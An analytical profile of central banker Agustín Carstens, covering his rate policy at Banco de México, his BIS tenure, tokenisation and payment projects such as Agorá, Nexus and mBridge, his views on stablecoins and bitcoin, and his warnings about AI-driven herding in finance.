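Critics asked why the bank was raising rates in December 2015, when inflation was the lowest on record and growth was weak. Carstens answered that a change in interest rates takes time to affect prices, so a central bank has to act on the inflation it expects. Some economists suspected that the bank was really targeting the exchange rate, because it watched the peso so closely. He replied that he had no particular level of the peso in mind, but that the bank could not ignore a sliding currency, because in an emerging economy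 it affects how people expect prices to change.

The sequence of events favours Carstens. Inflation was still within the range in December 2016, when the bank had already raised rates by 2.75 of the eventual four percentage points. In January 2017 the government freed petrol prices, which it had held down the year before, and inflation jumped from 3.36% to 4.72% in a month. It reached 6.66% in August. If the bank had waited for inflation to leave the range, most of the increases would have come after the shock. Some board members said the increases also gave the bank more room to set rates independently of the Federal Reserve, according to minutes summarised by Banorte (2017).

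In January 2017 Carstens warned that if the bank overreacted, rates could end up higher than necessary and hurt the economy (Erazo, 2017, *Mexico's Central Bank Chief*). The bank slowed to quarter-point rate increases in March. LatinFinance (2017) praised his assertive handling of the shocks after the US election.

Surveys suggest that analysts saw the petrol increase as a single jump. In the spring of 2017, they expected inflation to fall to 3.82% in 2018, above the target but inside the range. But core inflation, which leaves out energy and farm prices, was also above 4%, so the increases had spread beyond petrol. The weaker peso had been raising the price of goods since 2016, though without second-round effects at that point, according to CEFP's *Comentarios al Informe del III Trimestre de 2016 del Banco de México* (2016).

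In Carstens's last quarterly report, published in November 2017, the bank's researchers estimated that inflation would have peaked at 9.4% at the end of the year without the rate rises. Portal Político's *Indispensable mantener economía sólida para enfrentar retos* (2018) gives the actual figure as 6.77%, so by this estimate the rises lowered inflation by more than two and a half percentage points. That is a large effect given that most of the rises were less than 18 months old, and the researchers were assessing their own employer's policy.

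Another finding in the same report weakens the critics' case. Banorte's *Banxico's QIR* (2017) explained that the statistics office had revised its national output figures, and that on the new figures the economy had been running slightly above its normal capacity from 2015 to mid-2017. The slack that had seemed a reason not to raise rates in December 2015 may therefore not have existed. The bank did not know this when it raised rates, though, so the revision makes the decision look better but does not show that the board had read the economy correctly.

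The bank's inflation forecasts at the end of his term were too optimistic. It expected inflation to end 2017 at about 6.3% and return to 3% by the end of 2018. Within months of his departure, it raised the 2018 forecast to 3.8%. Inflation averaged 3.83% over his governorship, according to El Universal Querétaro, within the range but closer to its ceiling than to the target.

### The IMFC and the move to Basel

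Carstens still had influence at the IMF after losing to Lagarde, who won in 2011 with the help of votes from large emerging economies. In 2012, when Europe was the Fund's most pressing problem because of the euro crisis, Mexico held the presidency of the G20, and Carstens helped persuade those economies to join in lending the Fund almost half a trillion dollars more. The total also included large pledges from Europe and Japan.

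From 2015 to 2017 Carstens chaired the IMFC, the committee he had called quasi-ceremonial. Adriano compares his position to that of a company chairman, with Lagarde as chief executive. The comparison somewhat overstates the chair's power, because the committee only advises and its chair has to find agreement among ministers. But the post put him in regular contact with the people who choose the heads of international institutions, and Adriano considers his performance there decisive in winning support for his appointment as General Manager of the BIS. He had also sat on the BIS Board since 2011.

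On 1 December 2016 the BIS (2016) named Carstens its next General Manager, the first from an emerging economy, for a five-year term starting on 1 October 2017. He beat candidates including Benoît Cœuré of the European Central Bank. He planned to leave Banco de México on 1 July, more than four years before his second term ended. The peso had hit a record low after Trump's victory three weeks earlier, and it fell again on news of his departure. Critics said he was leaving at a bad time.

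In February 2017 President Enrique Peña Nieto asked Carstens to stay until 30 November, and a source at the central bank said Carstens had offered to stay longer (Martinez, 2017, *Mexico's president asks cenbank chief Carstens stay until Nov*). Central Banking's *Carstens agrees to stay at Bank of Mexico until December* attributed the extension to the uncertain economic outlook at home and abroad. Carstens then asked the BIS for a delay. The BIS (2017) agreed to move his start to 1 December, and Jaime Caruana, the outgoing General Manager, stayed on for the extra two months. Carstens had planned to take a three-month break between the jobs, so he remained governor for five months longer than planned.

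Peña Nieto did not name a successor until 28 November, two days before Carstens left. He chose Alejandro Díaz de León, who had joined the bank's board earlier that year, as Banorte's *Banxico has a new Governor* (2017) reported.

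## General Manager of the BIS: inflation, digital money and artificial intelligence

When Carstens moved to the BIS in December 2017, he gave up his vote on Mexico's interest rate for a job that did not involve setting rates. He ran the staff, the research and the investment of central banks' money, and reported to a board that included governors from member central banks.

The BIS also hosts the Basel Committee, which sets minimum standards for banks' capital and liquidity. These standards are not binding in a country until it adopts them. In *Strong together* (2024), Carstens called this "soft law" and defended it because it leaves national authorities politically accountable for the rules. Without binding standards, he could only urge countries that had delayed or weakened the reforms agreed after the 2008 crisis to finish them.

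### Running the institution

One of the main changes to the BIS in these years began while Carstens was still a governor. Its statutes gave the European founding members two board seats each, and changing this required the consent of six governments. Thomas Jordan, former chairman of the Swiss National Bank, said in the BIS's *Central banking in times of digitalisation and fragmentation* (2025) that Carstens played a pivotal role on the committee that rewrote the rule. The new rule took effect in January 2019. Five European countries gave up their second seat, three new countries joined and the board shrank from 21 directors to 18. Carstens had asked for a similar shift of power at the IMF in 2011, but at the BIS the countries that stood to lose power agreed to the change.

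Carstens's programme, Innovation BIS 2025, had 40 workstreams. Jordan said that new products attracted more deposits from central banks, diversifying investments raised income and lowered risk, and a trading room in Mexico City let the BIS operate around the clock. Jordan had chaired the board committee that oversaw this business, but he was speaking at a farewell tribute and gave no figures.

Carstens's five-year term was due to end in late 2022, but the BIS extended it and he stayed until the end of June 2025. Pablo Hernández de Cos, a former governor of the Bank of Spain, succeeded him.

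### The return of inflation

When Carstens arrived, many central banks were struggling to raise inflation to their targets. After the pandemic they faced the largest global rise in prices since the 1970s. Adriano credits a 2022 BIS report with being among the first to warn of the change, but US inflation had already reached 7% at the end of 2021.

In February 2025 Carstens argued that central banks had at first worried too much about inflation being too low. He criticised two of the tools they had used to raise it: quantitative easing, in which a central bank creates money to buy bonds and so pushes down long-term interest rates, and forward guidance, in which it tells markets what it expects to do with rates later. Both are hard to reverse when prices start rising, because the bank has to reduce a huge stock of bonds or go back on what it said. Carstens wanted central banks to use forward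 guidance more sparingly and to publish stress scenarios to make the uncertainty clearer.

Four months later, in his farewell speech, Carstens said that central banks had tightened policy "sharply and promptly" and reduced inflation at little cost to the economy. The tightening was sharp, but the US Federal Reserve did not raise rates until March 2022, when inflation was close to 8%. His own criticism in February helps to explain the delay.

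### From bitcoin to the Innovation Hub

In a lecture at Goethe University in Frankfurt in February 2018, Carstens made his best-known remark on digital money, that bitcoin had become "a combination of a bubble, a Ponzi scheme and an environmental disaster". According to the Bundesbank's *BIS General Manager Agustín Carstens*, he pointed out that no institution owes the holder of a bitcoin anything, whereas a bank deposit is a claim on a bank. He added that bitcoin's price moved too much for it to work as money and that producing new coins used as much electricity as Singapore. He wanted regulators to stop cryptocurrencies from becoming entangled with ordinary banks.

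This was poor as investment advice, because Bitcoin traded at around $7,000 that day and at more than $100,000 when he left the BIS. His argument about money holds up better, because nobody can sensibly set wages or rents in a unit whose value rises fifteenfold in seven years.

A trip to Asia in 2019 made Carstens more interested in what the technology could do for central banks. Adriano reports that he was impressed by Singapore and Hong Kong's work on retail payments and tokenisation, which means recording money or assets as digital tokens that include who owns them and the rules for their use. That year he set up the BIS Innovation Hub, where central banks build and test technology together, and chose Benoît Cœuré, one of his rivals for the BIS job, to run it.

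The BIS Innovation Hub was planned for a staff of four. By October 2024 it had more than 100 people in seven centres, with 28 projects complete and 27 under way. But in *The future of finance* (2024), Carstens admitted that all this innovation had had only "modest real-world impact". In his view, the technology worked, but nobody had agreed on how the pieces should fit together.

Roberto Campos Neto, who ran Brazil's central bank, called a March 2020 article by Carstens a major inspiration for Pix, the country's very popular instant payment system. But Pix started that November, so most of the design work must have been done before the article appeared.

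### The Finternet and the unified ledger

In April 2024 Carstens and Nandan Nilekani, the chairman of the Indian technology company Infosys, published a paper proposing a financial system they called the "Finternet". It would be built around unified ledgers, which are shared programmable platforms that hold tokenised central bank money, bank deposits and other assets such as government bonds.

Under the plan, commercial banks would still supply most of the money people use, and central banks would issue central bank digital currency (CBDC). Retail CBDC would be the digital equivalent of banknotes, and wholesale CBDC the equivalent of the reserves that banks hold at the central bank. Settling payments between banks in central bank money makes the payments final and keeps a euro in one bank worth the same as a euro in any other, which central bankers call the singleness of money.

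The attraction is easiest to see in a single payment. Suppose a furniture maker in Mexico owes a supplier in South Korea 10 million won. Today the payment might go like this:

1. The furniture maker's bank deducts pesos from its account. The bank has no direct link with the supplier's bank, so it sends a message to a correspondent bank, which holds accounts for foreign banks.
2. The correspondent checks both firms against sanctions and money-laundering rules, often partly by hand. If it has no link with the supplier's bank either, it passes the payment to another correspondent, which repeats the checks.
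3. One of the banks changes the pesos into won, probably by way of dollars.
4. The last correspondent pays the supplier's bank through South Korea's domestic system, and the supplier's bank credits its customer.

Each bank keeps its own records, so a misspelt name can hold up the payment for days.

On a unified ledger, the banks would write the whole payment as one transaction that goes through only if both firms pass the checks, the exchange rate is the agreed one and every bank has the money. Once the platform confirms all this, it makes four changes at the same moment. The furniture maker's peso deposit falls, its bank's peso reserves go to a currency dealer, the dealer's won reserves go to the supplier's bank, and the supplier's won deposit rises. Engineers call this all-or-nothing process atomic settlement.

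Someone still has to hold won and be willing to sell them, and each bank needs the money ready at that instant, when it might otherwise have until the end of the day. The law also has to recognise the result. Carstens conceded in *Technological innovation* (2024) that the technology was ahead of the legal, regulatory and operational arrangements.

### Three projects

Project Agorá is the BIS's main test of this idea. Seven central banks, including Banco de México and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, have worked on it with more than 40 financial institutions. In May 2026 they reported that their prototype could settle payments between banks in several currencies on an all-or-nothing basis. The BIS's *Project Agorá shows how tokenisation can improve wholesale cross-border payments* (2026) adds that lawyers found that final settlement was achievable in all seven jurisdictions, though the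 contracts and technical rules need more work. The Bank of Canada has joined, and the next stage will include transactions with real money in some of the currencies. Agorá is still an experiment and has no date for regular use.

Project Nexus connects countries' existing instant payment systems, so that most transfers between them should arrive within 60 seconds. Six countries linking their systems in pairs would need 15 connections, but with a common platform each country needs only one. The BIS's *Project Nexus* reports that India, Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore and Thailand set up a company in 2025 to run the network, and that the BIS has handed the project over.

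The Philippines expects to join Nexus in mid-2027, according to Manila Bulletin's *Philippines nears seamless cross-border payments with Project Nexus link* (2026). 홍 (2026) reported in *토큰증권부터 실시간 송금까지⋯세계 중앙은행 결제망 혁신 속도* that in November 2026 the company was still building the system for a 2027 start. Nexus, the Hub's most practical result so far, does not depend on tokens or a unified ledger, so it owes little to Carstens's larger vision.

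A third project, mBridge, let central banks, including those of China, Thailand and Saudi Arabia, exchange wholesale CBDC directly. The BIS announced in October 2024 that it was leaving the project, just after the BRICS, a group of emerging economies that includes Russia and China, held a summit in Kazan, Russia. There was speculation at the time that mBridge could help Russia evade sanctions. Carstens denied that the decision was political. He said the project had "graduated" after four years and its partners could carry on alone.

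Gallucci (2024), writing for Project Syndicate, doubted this, noting that as recently as June the BIS had welcomed Saudi Arabia and moved the project beyond the pilot stage. Carstens's explanation is also hard to reconcile with his remark, in the same interview, that mBridge was many years from being ready to operate. The BIS describes the platform as already able to handle real-value transactions where countries were prepared for them. He may have meant that a working platform is a long way from a dependable service, but the timing makes it likely that sanctions played some part.

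### The case for stablecoins

Supporters of stablecoins, privately issued tokens meant to keep a fixed value against a currency such as the dollar, can object that their tokens already cross borders at any hour, while central banks are still testing prototypes. Hernández (2026), in *21 grandes bancos globales preparan stablecoin en dólares para 2027*, reported that Bank of America, Citi, Santander and other large banks plan a dollar stablecoin as a reliable way to pay across borders.

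Carstens accepted that people were right to want better payments. In his farewell speech he warned against the "de-institutionalisation of money", meaning the belief that private tokens can replace money from central and commercial banks. He wanted public authorities to quickly offer something equally modern and more secure. A stablecoin's value depends on the assets behind it and the issuer's ability to sell them quickly. In March 2023 the dollar stablecoin USDC fell below 90 cents because its issuer had money in Silicon Valley Bank, which had just failed.

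That is a good reason to regulate stablecoins, but it doesn't provide an alternative for someone sending money home this month. His successor, Hernández de Cos, has maintained the same position, saying in August 2026 that tokenised deposits were the more compelling option, according to Reuters' *Stablecoins not a credible means of payment at scale, BIS chief says* (2026).

### Artificial intelligence: small steps or leaps

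Carstens was much less sure about artificial intelligence. At the BIS Innovation Summit on 6 May 2024, he described two ways for central banks to adopt new technology. Small steps improve existing systems cheaply and with little risk, but the new parts have to work with the old ones, which limits what they can do. Giant leaps replace the design altogether. He thought tokenisation needed a leap. He said advances in AI took months and sometimes weeks, and that he did not know which approach was right for it but hoped the audience would help him find out.

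A bank supervisor could take a small step by having a language model summarise the reports that banks send in, with staff checking the summaries. A leap would be to let AI systems monitor banks' positions continuously and select which banks to inspect. This might identify a failing bank weeks earlier, but it would be much harder to undo if the system turned out to miss problems.

Seven weeks later the BIS published its institutional view, separate from Carstens's own statements, in a chapter of its annual report. The BIS's *Artificial intelligence and the economy* (2024) told central banks to "raise their game", both in following AI's effects on the economy and in using it themselves. It also noted that only a handful of companies supplied the most advanced language models. The BIS's *Central banks must prepare for AI's profound impact on economy* (2024) listed dangers including new types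 of cyber attack and a worsening of old problems such as herding, runs and fire sales. The chapter's judgement that AI could not yet do work requiring logical reasoning is out of date.

Carstens was more specific in a dinner speech to a conference of the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank in Frankfurt on 3 September 2024. He said that automated models might make finance more procyclical, amplifying booms and slumps. For example, if house prices fall and every lender's model responds by cutting mortgages, fewer people can buy and prices fall further. He also listed banks' reliance on a few critical outside suppliers as a risk of digital finance in general, not only of AI.

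He spent longer on supervisors. He said most agencies would be short of people who could work with AI and needed money to hire and train staff who could build and test models. He suggested reviewing how countries fund supervision, including through levies on the industry. The shortage of skilled staff may matter more than a market crash, because an agency with nobody who understands a bank's model has to rely on the bank's own assessment of it.

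By the time of his farewell speech on 27 June 2025, Carstens was mainly worried that public authorities were moving too slowly on AI. He said that they had to understand it and build it into their own work, and that "there is a sense that we are falling behind". He did not say how far behind they were, and he still had not said whether they should catch up gradually or in large jumps.

### When every bank has the same adviser

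In 2026 Carstens gave the welcome address at the Point Zero Forum, a finance and technology conference in Zurich. According to the organiser's summary, GFTN's *Point Zero Forum 2026 Welcome Address by Agustín Carstens* (2026), he was less worried about AI failing inside one institution than about dozens of important institutions using systems with the same data, vendors and logic. One signal could then trigger the same response everywhere, with no human judgement in between. The summary is not a transcript, so the phrasing may not be his.

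Suppose ten banks each lend $500 million overnight to an eleventh, which is sound and holds $2 billion in cash. If the ten use different tools to judge risk and a false report of losses at the eleventh bank appears, perhaps three stop lending. The eleventh bank repays their $1.5 billion from its cash. If all ten use the same vendor's tool, and that tool treats the report as true, they all stop lending within minutes. The bank then has to repay $5 billion and may fail within hours, even though it was sound.

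Each of the ten lenders acted sensibly when it cut a risky loan on the advice of a tool that may have a better record than its own staff. A supervisor who inspected the banks one at a time would find nothing wrong, because the danger comes from their reliance on the same vendors and data. To detect it, the supervisor would have to know which vendors and data all the banks use.

People can panic together without any software, as investors in Mexico did in 1994. Banks that share tools may still react differently, since they can set different limits and keep staff who may overrule the advice. According to the summary, nearly 90% of major financial institutions have adopted AI, but that figure gives little indication of how many use the same systems or let them act alone. The danger Carstens identified is plausible, but its size is unknown.

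He also said it was unclear who would be responsible for the harm: the institution, the vendor or whoever assembled the training data. In the example, the lenders could blame the tool, the vendor could say that the banks chose how to use it, and both could blame the false report. Supervisors generally hold a bank responsible for work it outsources, but that leaves open who should compensate the failed bank's shareholders when ten lenders each made a defensible decision.

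### After Basel

Carstens has taken private-sector posts since leaving the BIS. In April 2026, PesoMXN's *Agustín Carstens se suma a UBS* reported that he had joined the board of UBS, Switzerland's largest bank, as well as its corporate culture and responsibility committee and its governance and nominations committee. He is also a member of the Visa Economic Empowerment Institute and of the international advisory board of GFTN, which organised the Zurich forum.

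His new posts at UBS and Visa give him a stake in a debate he used to follow as a public official, which matters when he speaks about payments or AI. UBS takes deposits, and his preferred system would keep deposits at the centre of finance. Visa runs a payment network that stablecoins could either compete with or use. His support for tokenised deposits dates from his time at the BIS, so the new posts cannot explain it.

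His view of stablecoins has softened since he left. In February 2026 he told a financial technology festival in Mexico that a currency that needs the word "stable" in front of it is not stable. But El Cronista's *Carstens pone en duda la estabilidad de las stablecoins* (2026) reported that in the same talk he included regulated stablecoins among the kinds of money he expected in future, alongside cash, bank money and central bank digital money. GFTN's summary of the Zurich address goes further, reporting that he has changed his mind and now sees value in stablecoins for lowering costs and reaching people without bank accounts. He still thought regulation differed too much between countries for people to trust stablecoins fully, and he wanted central banks to move faster on wholesale CBDC.

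Carstens remains critical of bitcoin. In October 2026, El Imparcial's *Agustín Carstens pasó por Banxico* reported that he called it and other cryptocurrencies "dinero inventado" (invented money) and looked back at attempts to launch private currencies since the 16th century.
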